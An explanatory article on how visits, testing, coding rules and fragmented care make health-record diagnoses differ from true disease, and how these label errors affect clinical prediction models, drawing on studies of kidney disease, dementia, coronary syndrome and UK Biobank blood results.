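# How Visits, Coding and Fragmented Care Distort Diagnoses in Health Records, and What This Does to Clinical Prediction Models

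## How a diagnosis gets into the record and becomes a training label

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood results and past illnesses, and returns the probability that the patient has a certain illness or will develop it within some period. Clinicians use such models to help decide whom to test, watch more closely or treat early. To build one, developers collect the records of many past patients, give each patient a training label of case or non-case, and adjust the model so that its probabilities fit the labels closely. They usually then test the model against the same kind of labels in patients whose records they didn't use to build it.

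Many of these labels come from electronic health records, the software in which clinics and hospitals keep their notes, test results, prescriptions and diagnoses. Re-examining hundreds of thousands of people to find out who was really ill would cost too much, so developers look for a diagnosis in the record instead. Whether they find one depends on the disease, but also on whether the patient came in, whether anyone ordered the right test, how staff write notes and assign codes, how the hospital earns its money, and whether the patient received care elsewhere.

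The true condition, D, is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, regardless of what is recorded. The recorded label, Y, is 1 if the patient's record meets the developers' rule for having the disease, and 0 otherwise. A model trained on these labels learns to predict Y, but the clinician using it generally wants to know D.

### One patient, from illness to label

Chronic kidney disease is a convenient example because stored blood results provide a rough independent check on D. Many illnesses, such as depression, have no similar check.

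A hypothetical 66-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has begun to lose kidney function. Laboratories measure this with the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which approximates how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute and is calculated from a waste product in the blood. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease*, give the usual criteria for the disease: two eGFR results below 60 at least 90 days apart, or a persistent leak of the protein albumin into the urine. Her eGFR has settled at 54, which puts her in stage 3a of five stages, so D is 1. She feels well, as most people do at this point, so she has no reason to see anyone about her kidneys.

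She sees a doctor about her diabetes, but the doctor still has to order the test. Many patients are never tested, and differences in testing alone can determine who appears ill in the record. *An exploration of under-registration of chronic kidney disease stages 3–5* found that 55.6% of adults in the Belgian general practices it studied had no eGFR result. Diabetes should prompt testing because it is a leading cause of kidney disease. Yet Fung, Haghamad and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective multi-site examination of chronic kidney disease using longitudinal laboratory results*, found that 59%, 83% and 77% of patients with diabetes at three US health systems had not had the recommended pair of blood and urine tests within the year. The urine test matters most in stages 1 and 2, when the eGFR is still above 60 and the blood result alone looks unremarkable.

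If both results come back low, someone still has to connect them and conclude that the patient has a disease. In *General practitioners' assessment and management of chronic kidney disease in older patients*, Guppy, Bowles and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 Australian general practitioners (GPs), some of whom regarded falling kidney function in old age as expected. One described telling patients over 70 that "this is normal". According to *Chronic kidney disease and the alternative labels used by GPs in Australia*, other GPs avoid the words "chronic" or "disease" so as not to frighten older people with mild loss of function. Interviews with 27 doctors cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they do show that a missing diagnosis may reflect a considered judgment as well as an oversight.

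The doctor then writes "mild renal impairment, repeat bloods in six months" in a note. Another doctor would understand this, but a program that searches only for diagnosis codes would miss it. In *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*, Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) point out that free text often contains information that the codes lack.

A patient's disease is easy to count only if somebody enters it in a structured field, such as the problem list. The physician Lawrence Weed proposed this running list of a patient's important conditions as a guide to care. Clinicians keep it for themselves and one another, and they keep it unevenly. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (Wright, Schreiber and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one US network the list was 78.5% complete for breast cancer but 4.7% complete for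 renal insufficiency or failure. Clinicians told the same research group that they had stopped updating lists because the lists were already so incomplete, which made them even less complete. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* describes lists that are also cluttered with minor or inactive problems that nobody removes.

The other common field holds a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue of illnesses that the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. The ICD has provided comparable statistics on illness and death for more than a century, and health systems also use it for payment, planning and monitoring the quality of care. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* includes research among the classification's uses, but the people who enter the codes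 are not doing research. In US outpatient care, the treating doctor generally picks the code as one more administrative task. After a hospital stay, a professional coder reads the chart and assigns the codes, which then determine the payment group (*A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*). The codes go to the insurer on a claim, which is a request for payment. Claims data exist so that the insurer can settle that request, and none of these systems was created as a research register of who has which disease.

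The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) set the US rules for choosing a diagnosis code. They are published by two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance schemes, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Under these rules, a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is sufficient, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. If a doctor writes "chronic kidney disease" after a single low eGFR result, perhaps during a spell of dehydration, the code is therefore valid even though the label is false. A hospital coder who notices two low eGFR results is not allowed to code them unless the provider has indicated that they matter, but may ask the provider about them.

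The rules for coding an uncertain diagnosis depend on where the patient was seen. If a hospital doctor's final diagnosis at discharge reads "probable chronic kidney disease", the coder must code the disease as if it were established, but if a doctor writes the same words after an office visit, the coder may not code the disease. Our patient's Y can therefore differ between the two settings even when the state of the kidneys and the wording of the note are the same.

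Finally, model developers need a rule that turns the record into a yes-or-no label. *The ICD-9 to ICD-10 transition has not improved identification* gives two rules for kidney disease. One requires two low eGFR results at least 90 days apart with no higher result between them, and the other requires any code from a list of kidney codes. The choice of rule can greatly change who gets the label. *Development and validation of algorithms to identify patients with chronic kidney disease* compared two rules with clinicians' diagnoses in Australia's Northern Territory. Codes caught 72% of people with kidney disease of any stage and wrongly flagged 3% of people without it. An algorithm that used laboratory results caught 93% and wrongly flagged 27%. When the algorithm required two raised urine results instead of one, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 6%.

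The record can also get the timing of a diagnosis wrong. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, hospital codes are usually added after discharge and don't show when the diagnosis was made. In the Belgian practices, 68% of patients who met the laboratory criteria for kidney disease still had no code six months later. Most of those never received one during follow-up, and the rest waited 1.94 years on average. A model built on these codes to predict new kidney disease within a year would treat many of them as healthy people who later fell ill.

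At three US health systems, Fung and colleagues found diagnosis codes for only 5%, 37% and 25% of patients whose laboratory results in that system showed evidence of stage 3 or 4 chronic kidney disease. Most of the uncoded patients were in stage 3a, like the woman in the example. *Association between practice coding of chronic kidney disease (CKD) in primary care* cites an audit in England and Wales in which about 30% of patients with stage 3–5 disease had no code. *First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD* reports that 96.9% of people in its Japanese clinics still had no code a year after meeting the criteria. The time windows and code lists differ, so these figures can't be used to rank countries. Stewart and colleagues also stress that an uncoded patient is not necessarily undiagnosed, since the doctor or patient may know about the disease, and that a terminally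 ill patient may gain little from another entry.

Diagnoses added in error are harder to count. *The Need for Improved Identification and Accurate Classification* reports that, in UK practice data from 2009, 43.6% of patients with a kidney disease label had no biochemical evidence of stages 3–5. That figure is old, and a code without a supporting test result is not necessarily wrong. At one of the US systems, 49% of all the kidney patients Fung and colleagues identified had a code but no laboratory evidence in that system's own records, quite possibly because another provider had done the testing.

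### Three roles for the same codes

So far the code has been the outcome that the model predicts. Codes also serve as inputs. A model for heart failure may use a kidney disease code as a risk factor, and will normally treat the absence of a code as the absence of disease. Developers also often use codes to select the patients in the dataset. If they want to predict kidney failure among people with chronic kidney disease, and they find those people by code, our patient is left out, and the model learns about kidney disease only from patients whose doctors recorded it.

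A clinic that codes thoroughly tends to record more of both the diagnoses used as model inputs and those used as outcomes for the same patients, so a model may find a link between two diagnoses that partly reflects how thoroughly the clinic codes.

### Measuring the gap between label and disease

Researchers measure a label's quality by comparing it with a better source, such as laboratory results or a specialist's reading of the full chart. *Validation of a Classification Algorithm for Chronic Kidney Disease* checked a rule for administrative data against blood tests in the Lazio region of Italy. The first three examples below use its results, scaled to 1,000 people. The other two measures describe a model's predictions, and their examples are invented.

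| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording sensitivity, P(Y=1 given D=1) | Share of people with the condition whose record shows it | Of 111 people with kidney disease, the record shows 57: 51% |
| Recording specificity, P(Y=0 given D=0) | Share of people without the condition whose record does not show it | Of 889 people without it, the record correctly leaves out 858: 96.5% |
| Positive predictive value, P(D=1 given Y=1) | Share of people with a positive label who have the condition | Of 88 people with the label, 57 have the disease: about 65% |
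| Discrimination (AUROC) | Probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | At 0.80, the case gets the higher score in 80 of 100 random pairs |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and the frequency of the outcome | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 turn out to be cases |

Everyone in the Lazio comparison had at least two blood tests, so the 51% is silent about people whom nobody tested.

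The share of people who carry the label follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share who truly have the disease. Labelled people are either ill people whom the record caught or well people whom it flagged by mistake, and adding the two groups gives

P(Y=1) = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

For Lazio, the share of people labelled with the disease is 0.51 × 0.111 + 0.035 × 0.889, or about 8.8%, while the true prevalence is 11.1%. A model whose average prediction matched the labelled share would look well calibrated but would underestimate the true prevalence.

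The errors can also raise the total. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a label with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If 10% of people are ill, the record shows 16%, because even a low error rate among the many healthy people produces more false cases than there are missed ones. If 25% are ill, the record also shows 25%, because the false cases and missed cases cancel out. Many individual labels are still wrong, so a plausible overall rate is poor evidence that the labels are good.

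Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence. The Lazio rule had higher sensitivity (62.9%) and specificity (98.1%) for advanced kidney disease than for kidney disease in general, but only 2% of people had the advanced form, and the positive predictive value fell to 40.4%.

Codes often miss other conditions besides kidney disease. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies of diagnosis codes across nearly the whole of medicine. The middle half of the specificity results ranged from 90.0% to 99.6%, and the middle half of the sensitivity results ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%. In general, then, a code is fairly good evidence that a patient has a common disease, but a missing code is much weaker evidence that the patient doesn't have it. True sensitivity may be even lower, because about half of the studies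 used medical charts as the reference, and a chart cannot reveal a disease that nobody looked for.

### Error that depends on the patient or the place

You can't tell from an average sensitivity whether the record misses people at random. Errors are random here if everyone with the disease has the same chance of a positive label and everyone without it has the same chance of a false positive. If we apply Goldstein and colleagues' label, with the same error rates, to two groups of patients with true prevalences of 20% and 10%, the record shows 22% and 16%. Both figures are too high and the gap between them has shrunk, but the sicker group still looks sicker, and a model trained on these labels can still rank patients in roughly the right order.

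If sensitivity falls to 0.3 in the sicker group only, perhaps because its members see doctors less often, the recorded rate is 14% for them and 16% for the others. A model trained on these records will learn this reversed order as a fact about the disease. Adding more records does not help, because they repeat the same error. Testing the model on held-back patients will not reveal the error if their labels come from the same clinics, because its predictions will match those labels and its AUROC will look fine. Sensitivity can also differ between hospitals, which can cause prediction errors when a model moves from one to another.

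Purely random error is probably rare. When validation studies leave room for doubt, as they usually do, Goldstein and colleagues consider it most defensible to assume that error varies between groups. In the US, *CKD Prevalence in the Military Health System* found uncoded kidney disease in groups that doctors traditionally consider at low risk, and the uncoded patients had also had fewer kidney tests. The institution matters at least as much. *Problem list completeness in electronic health records* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2015) found that, across ten institutions, the share of patients with laboratory evidence of diabetes who had it on their problem list ranged from 60.2% to 99.4%. The paper attributed the high scores to institutional factors such as financial incentives, links between the list and billing codes, and organisational culture.

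A 2023 trial by Wright and colleagues provides clear evidence that the number of recorded diagnoses can change even when patients' health does not. They randomly assigned clinicians at four US health systems either to see or not to see an alert whenever a patient's data suggested one of 12 heart, lung and blood diseases that was missing from the problem list. Over the following year, clinicians who saw the alerts added 75,088 of these problems, and those who did not added 15,007. Because the assignment was random, there is no reason to think that the first group's patients were sicker, but a developer who used new problem-list entries as labels would have found about five times as many cases among them.

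## Visits and tests decide who is recorded as ill

The alerts in Wright and colleagues' trial could only add diagnoses for patients who were already seeing a clinician and whose data pointed to a disease. Much of the difference between records arises earlier, because people with the same disease differ in whether they make an appointment, and doctors differ in whether they think a blood test is needed.

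### Informed presence

Sicker people, and people who worry more about their health, see doctors more often, so their records hold more data and diagnoses. Researchers call this informed presence. Some of the extra diagnoses reflect extra disease, but more visits also make a disease of the same severity more likely to be recorded.

Suppose a disease causes no symptoms, and each visit to a doctor has a 10% chance of leading to its diagnosis. Someone with the disease has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of being diagnosed after two visits and a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance after ten. If each visit also carries a 0.5% chance of a wrong diagnosis, a healthy person's chance of receiving one rises from 1% after two visits to 5% after ten. More visits therefore raise recording sensitivity and lower recording specificity. In practice, sensitivity probably rises less steeply than this, because a doctor who has overlooked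 something once is likely to overlook it again.

Sicker patients have more data in their health records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) measured sickness by the grade that anaesthetists give patients before a procedure. This grade rests partly on examining the patient and talking to the family, so it doesn't simply reflect the amount of data in the record. The study counted the days with data in the year before the anaesthetic for 10,000 patients at three New York hospitals. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, procedure and several other factors, patients with a life-threatening disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A quarter of all the patients had no laboratory results that year, and 54% had no medication orders. Developers often keep only patients with enough data to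 analyse, which over-represents sick patients in the dataset.

A doctor's decision to order a test can be more informative than the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), having an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, whatever the result. With so many patients, even a weak association will be statistically significant, so the 86% is a poor guide to how strongly orders predict survival. Their comparison of test results with test timing is more informative. Timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors ordered the test, predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). RNZCGP's *Biases in electronic health record date*, a summary of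 the study from New Zealand's college of general practitioners, gives the example of a test ordered at 4am that comes back normal, even though a doctor was worried enough to order it in the middle of the night.

### Detection bias

Detection bias occurs when one event in a patient's life changes the chance that doctors find an unrelated disease. For example, a 78-year-old woman with early memory loss breaks her wrist. She goes to hospital and returns for several check-ups, where a nurse notices that she can't remember instructions. Her GP refers her to a memory clinic, and four months after the fracture her record contains a dementia code. Her neighbour is just as forgetful but hasn't broken a bone and sees no doctor, so her record has no dementia code. Across thousands of such pairs, fractures will appear to lead to dementia.

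Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Bias in EHR-Based Research on Clinical Exposures and Dementia*, tried to estimate the size of this bias. They followed 137,374 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and 91,018 in All of Us, a similar American one. Everyone was at least 55 and had no dementia diagnosis at the start. The researchers looked at dementia diagnoses after seven other conditions. Some of these are accepted risk factors for dementia, such as type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, and others have no obvious connection to it, such as kidney stones and a broken forearm. The hazard ratios, which compare the rate of new dementia diagnoses in people with and without the earlier condition, were above 1 for all seven conditions in both cohorts, ranging from 1.18 to 3.51.

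The timing is the best evidence that visits played a part. Any brain damage from diabetes should build up over many years, whereas extra medical attention is greatest right after a new diagnosis. For most of the seven conditions, the hazard ratio was highest in the first year and then fell. After gastrointestinal bleeding, it fell from 2.17 in the first year to 1.46 over the next four in UK Biobank, and from 2.56 to 2.14 in All of Us. Averaged over all conditions, the first-year ratio was 1.60 times the long-run one, but Wang and colleagues treat this average with great caution because the individual figures ranged from 0.74 to 3.53. The diabetes results also suggest that visits played a part, since the hazard ratios were 1.94 and 2.43 in the two cohorts but about 1.6 in a pooled analysis of studies that followed people under a research protocol.

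Extra visits can't fully explain the peak in dementia diagnoses. In the year after a broken forearm, visits rose by 15% in UK Biobank and 28% in All of Us relative to people without one. After gastrointestinal bleeding in UK Biobank, visits did not rise, yet dementia diagnoses still peaked in that first year. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these diagnoses were wrong, since a serious illness can cause temporary confusion (delirium) that resembles dementia. The two explanations pose different problems for model developers, because finding real dementia sooner raises recording sensitivity among people with a recent illness, while mistaking delirium for dementia lowers recording specificity.

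The distortion can be larger when both diagnoses come from the same records. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* (Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues, 2024) examined asthma and diabetes in 454,612 adults aged 18 to 44 at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of diabetes in people with and without asthma, was 3.01 in the records, 1.23 in a national telephone survey and 1.38 in a second survey that included blood tests. Patients with a recorded diabetes diagnosis averaged 45 encounters with the system, against 14 for everyone else, so they had about three times as many opportunities to have asthma recorded. Adjusting for the number of encounters lowered the odds ratio in the records to 1.42.

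The drop is large, but it isn't an exact measure of how much of the association visits created. Diabetes itself sends people to the doctor, so adjusting for visits may also remove part of a real association or introduce a new error. The surveys are also imperfect benchmarks. The telephone survey asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the condition, and patients of a large hospital system may have more illnesses than Americans in general. Still, in a model trained on the unadjusted records, asthma would predict diabetes much more strongly than it does in the surveys.

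### When developers count untested patients as healthy

Some outcomes are known only for patients whom a clinician chose to test, a situation computer scientists call selective labels. Developers can count the untested patients as healthy, or leave them out and train only on the tested ones.

Untested patients are often counted as healthy. Many models for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, define the disease by laboratory results, so a patient without those results is counted as not having it. In that case, if the test is perfectly accurate, recording sensitivity (the share of ill people who are recorded as ill) equals the share of ill people whom doctors test. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are ill. If doctors test 80 of the ill people in one group and 50 in the other, the recorded rates would be 8% and 5%, although the true rate in both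 is 10%.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a lower testing rate among patients at the same risk. Either can occur without the other. If doctors test 30% of each group but one group has twice as much disease, that group is undertested even though the rates are equal. Unequal rates may be harmless if one group needs fewer tests. Many developers use MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency and intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. In this database, Chang and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to order several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, for Black patients than for White patients. They note that this does not prove undertesting, because the comparison does not show how many patients in each group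 needed the test.

Undertesting a group sometimes, but not always, makes a model rank patients in that group less well. Chang and colleagues worked out when it does, using mathematics and simulated patients whose data fully determined whether they were ill. If two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and those characteristics carry the same risk in both, the model ranks patients equally well in both groups because its inputs do not distinguish them. But the missed cases in the undertested group will lower the predicted risks in both.

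A gap in AUROC opens if doctors undertest the group with more high-risk patients. In the simulations, undertesting the lower-risk group instead produced a gap of at most 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss. A gap can also open if the disease looks different in the two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If doctors choose whom to test by the signs typical of men, they will miss some women at very high risk, and a model trained on the results will rank those women low.

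Using such a model can make its future training data worse. A low predicted risk discourages the doctor from testing, and the next dataset then records the untested patient as healthy.

### When developers train only on tested patients

Leaving out untested patients avoids these false negatives, but the model then learns only from people whom doctors already suspected of being ill. Research on acute coronary syndrome shows how badly this can go. The syndrome is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and it includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors usually begin with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, but to see a blocked artery they have to thread a catheter to the heart. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) took three large ECG models and trained them further on emergency patients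 who had undergone this procedure, to predict from the ECG who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days.

Among patients who had the procedure, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Schubert and colleagues then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither this procedure nor a stress test. No one knew the state of these patients' arteries, so the researchers checked for major cardiac events within 30 days. All three models did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478, because they tended to give higher scores to patients who had no such event.

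An ECG can miss some heart disease, such as unstable angina. A doctor who sees a normal ECG usually won't order an invasive test unless the patient's symptoms or blood results are alarming. The few patients with normal ECGs who do have the test are therefore sicker than most patients with normal ECGs.

An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse. It has 1,000 patients with normal ECGs and 1,000 with abnormal ones. In each group, 100 patients have disease that does not affect the ECG. Another 270 in the abnormal group have disease that does affect it. Doctors test 90% of the abnormal group. In the normal group, they test 80 of the 100 ill patients, because of their symptoms, and 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

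| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, among all patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) |
| Ill, among tested patients | 80 of 170 (47%) | 333 of 900 (37%) |
| Ill, among untested patients | 20 of 830 (2%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that a normal ECG means higher risk among them, but it means lower risk among the untested patients, for whom a doctor might want a prediction.

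Schubert and colleagues checked this account by training separate models for different forms of the syndrome. They used a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone angiography, X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries. Three models for types of heart attack still had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 in the untested American patients. The model for unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. Cardiac events followed in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it scored lowest and in 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. A model for all forms together had an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance.

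The choice of whom to test may not explain all of the reversal. The researchers also had to switch outcomes, from treatment of an artery to cardiac events, which have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome. Even among patients who had the invasive procedure, the unstable angina model ranked them the wrong way round for cardiac events, with an AUROC of 0.402, so the change of outcome probably accounts for some of the failure. The AUROC was lower still among untested patients. In a simulation, selective testing alone lowered the AUROC to 0.378. Weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones made no difference when the weights used only the ECG. When the weights also used the symptoms that had prompted the tests, the AUROC rose to 0.638, but real records often don't contain everything the doctor noticed.

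### Blood tests that no doctor ordered

Ordinary records can't show what a test would have found in patients whom doctors didn't test. UK Biobank has results for such patients because it took blood from its volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010 and analysed it whether or not they had a medical reason for a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants whose general practice data covered at least the year before enrolment.

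The researchers used blood tests to define three conditions. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, and the diabetes range began at 48 mmol/mol. Reduced kidney function meant an eGFR below 60 on each of two blood markers. Anaemia meant haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men. These results are an imperfect substitute for the true condition D, because a single blood sample can't establish a lasting disease. The researchers counted participants as recorded if they had a diagnosis code, a self-reported diagnosis or, for diabetes and anaemia, a relevant medicine. They then followed the unrecorded participants for a median of 7.3 years to see when a code or prescription appeared.

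| | Diabetes | Reduced kidney function | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a result in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Of these, no record at enrolment | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of the unrecorded, recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Recorded within a year of a first abnormal result in general practice | 81% | 37% | 38% |

A lack of testing explains only part of this. During follow-up, GPs retested between 85% and 97% of the unrecorded participants, depending on the condition. For reduced kidney function and anaemia, most patients still had no code or prescription a year after the GP's own test had come back abnormal. Even after a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, only 36% of the still unrecorded patients with reduced kidney function and 24% of those with anaemia gained a record in the following year. Some GPs were no doubt making a reasonable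 judgment about a borderline value. Within five years, 23% of people just below the anaemia threshold had a record, compared with 54% of those at least 2 g/dL below it, which still left almost half of the people with marked anaemia unrecorded.

The omissions also followed a pattern. Jeong and colleagues could predict which participants with a disease-range result already had a recorded diagnosis, using facts such as age, sex, number of contacts with the practice and prescriptions in the previous year. The AUROCs were 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney function and 0.67 for anaemia. Among participants with a diabetes-range result, 20% of the tenth with the lowest predicted chance of a recorded diagnosis had one, compared with 98% of the highest tenth. Part of this is circular, because a diagnosis of diabetes leads to regular check-ups and prescriptions. A model trained on recorded diagnoses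 can use the same signs of medical attention to identify people whom doctors have already diagnosed.

#### Who was missed

Health records can miss less disease in disadvantaged groups, as Jeong and colleagues found for anaemia. Among people whose anaemia was unrecorded at enrolment, 36% of those in the most deprived fifth had a record within five years, compared with 25% in the least deprived fifth, as did 44% of non-white participants and 30% of white participants. Both disadvantaged groups were also more likely to have a record at enrolment. More severe anaemia did not explain these differences, and inherited blood disorders, which are more common in some ethnic minorities, explained only a small part of the difference by ethnicity.

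The other conditions did not clearly show the same pattern. For kidney function, the researchers found no clear difference by deprivation, and there were too few unrecorded non-white participants for a direct comparison. For diabetes, non-white participants were somewhat less likely to gain a record within five years (75% against 82%), although the difference could be due to chance. The study cannot show why doctors recorded anaemia more often in deprived and non-white patients, but more frequent contact with doctors is one possibility. A developer who adjusted every label, assuming that poorer patients have more missing diagnoses, would have made the anaemia labels worse.

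#### What the missing diagnoses cost

Jeong and colleagues next asked how much these labels matter for case finding, which means choosing whom to test among people without a diagnosis. They trained one set of models to predict recorded diagnoses and another to predict the enrolment blood results. Both sets used the same information from before enrolment, including age, contacts with the health service and codes from the previous year. They then applied each model to people without a recorded diagnosis who were not in its training data, selected the 10% with the highest scores as the people to test, and counted how many had a blood result in the disease range.

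| Cases found per 1,000 people tested | Diabetes | Reduced kidney function | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on recorded diagnoses | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Model trained on blood results | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |
| Shortfall with recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

These figures are for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. For anaemia, a clinic would need 15 tests to find one case with the first model and 11 with the second, compared with 33 if it tested people at random. Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave similar shortfalls for diabetes and anaemia. For kidney function it showed no shortfall at first, apparently because there were too few cases to learn from so many variables. The shortfall was 17% once the researchers removed the detailed code history.

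The labels may not account for all of the 23–29% difference, because the two models also trained on different people. The model for blood results trained only on people without a recorded diagnosis, the group it would be used on, while the model for recorded diagnoses trained on everyone. For a fairer comparison, Jeong and colleagues trained a third model on everyone and counted people as cases if they had either a recorded diagnosis or a disease-range blood result. The model trained on recorded diagnoses alone found 8–20% fewer cases than this third model. Missing diagnoses evidently do harm, but less than the 23–29% difference suggests.

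The choice of label also changed who would be tested. For diabetes, the model trained on records selected 26% of non-white participants with no recorded diagnosis, and the model trained on blood results selected 74%. The share of non-white cases found rose from 32% to 89%, while the share of white cases found stayed at 18%. Finding those extra cases would take a great many tests. Under either model, about 3% of the tests in the non-white group would give a result in the diabetes range. Some of those results may overstate the disease, because HbA1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

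#### Why later diagnoses favoured a different model

Few developers have blood results for everyone. They usually judge a case-finding model by waiting to see who receives a diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues tried this too, comparing the model trained on blood results with one trained to predict a first record within five years. Their AUROCs for anaemia depended on which outcome the researchers used as the standard:

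| Anaemia model trained on | Judged by haemoglobin at enrolment | Judged by a record within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Blood results at enrolment | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| A record within five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The two standards pick out largely different people. Of the participants who had anaemia at enrolment but no record of it, only 31% had a record five years later. The study's figures imply that about 15% of the people who gained an anaemia record in those five years had low haemoglobin at enrolment. Most of the others became anaemic later. A model can therefore predict later diagnoses well by identifying who will fall ill and who sees doctors often, yet be rather poor at finding people who are anaemic today.

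Later diagnoses worked better as a substitute in diabetes, where the two models found almost the same number of existing cases. Doctors record most diabetes fairly quickly, and people who develop it later often already have raised blood sugar, so similar characteristics may predict existing and later diabetes. But a new code can mislead about when the disease began. Of the participants whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% were already in the diabetes range when they enrolled.

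#### Correcting for the chance of being recorded

Methods for learning from incomplete positive labels often assume that every ill person has the same chance of being recorded. Since the blood results showed this to be false, Jeong and colleagues tested a correction that lets the chance vary. Call g the predicted probability that a person has a record, and c the probability that someone like them has a record if they have either a record or a disease-range result. The share of such people with one or the other is then g/c. Taking away those with a record, and dividing by the share without one, gives the probability that an unrecorded person has a disease-range result:

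(g/c − g) / (1 − g).

If the chance of a recorded diagnosis (g) is 10% and the chance that an ill person's illness is recorded (c) is 50%, someone with no recorded diagnosis has an 11% chance of being ill. If c is 90%, that chance is 1.2%. A model trained on records can therefore give two undiagnosed people the same risk even though one stands to gain nine times as much from a test.

With logistic regression, the correction raised the number of anaemia cases found per 1,000 tests from 57 to 74, about as many as training directly on blood results. With gradient boosting, the correction raised the number from 67 to 81, short of the 90 from direct training, and it made almost no difference for diabetes. The researchers could estimate c only because they had everyone's blood results. For diabetes and kidney function, training directly on results from just a random 10% of the training participants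 worked about as well as the correction, and for anaemia it worked better. Developers who can obtain some independent measurements may therefore do best to train on them. Without any, they will have to make assumptions about c that the records alone can't confirm.

#### How far the results can be trusted

The study's main weakness is its reliance on a single blood sample. Some participants were measured again in 2012–2013, and of those who still had no anaemia record, only 26% were still anaemic. Many of the "missed" cases may therefore have been brief dips that no doctor needed to record. However, the 26% figure excludes people who had gained a record in the meantime, whose anaemia may well have lasted longer. The shortfall also grew when the researchers counted only clearer cases, when it should have shrunk if harmless borderline results explained all of it. The model trained on recorded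 diagnoses found 48% fewer people with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL and 32% fewer with HbA1c of 53 mmol/mol or more.

UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the British population, so the shares of cases that go unrecorded may be different elsewhere. The general practice data also end in 2016–2017, and practices may record these conditions differently now. The study did not measure whether finding these cases would help patients, and some people with mildly abnormal results would gain little from a diagnosis.

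### The case for using visit patterns as predictors

A developer might reasonably want to use the information that visits and tests carry. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 articles on how to do so and recommends that developers consider these methods. Epidemiologists usually treat irregular visits as a nuisance because they want to know whether one thing causes another. Developers of prediction models mainly want accurate predictions, so they can use a doctor's decision to order a test without knowing exactly what prompted it.

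The simplest method adds a variable for whether a measurement exists. Suppose a model predicts death in intensive care partly from bilirubin, a marker of liver function that doctors measure only in some patients. The developer fills in a plausible value where bilirubin is missing and adds a variable that is 1 if nobody measured it and 0 otherwise. The model can then learn that patients whose doctors saw no need for the test tend to do better. A count of tests over the past day carries more information, and the most complex methods jointly model the timing of tests and the patient's unobserved state of health. Of the 36 articles, 24 used missing-value indicators or simple summaries such as counts.

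These methods depend on doctors continuing to order tests for the same reasons. If a hospital begins measuring bilirubin in every patient on admission, having a result no longer indicates that a doctor was concerned, but the model will still count it as a warning sign. The same can happen when the model is used at another hospital. The model itself can also cause the problem, since staff will start measuring whatever inputs it requires. Sisk and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a high predicted risk leads to closer monitoring, which then raises the predicted risk. They recommend checking such models regularly and updating them if necessary.

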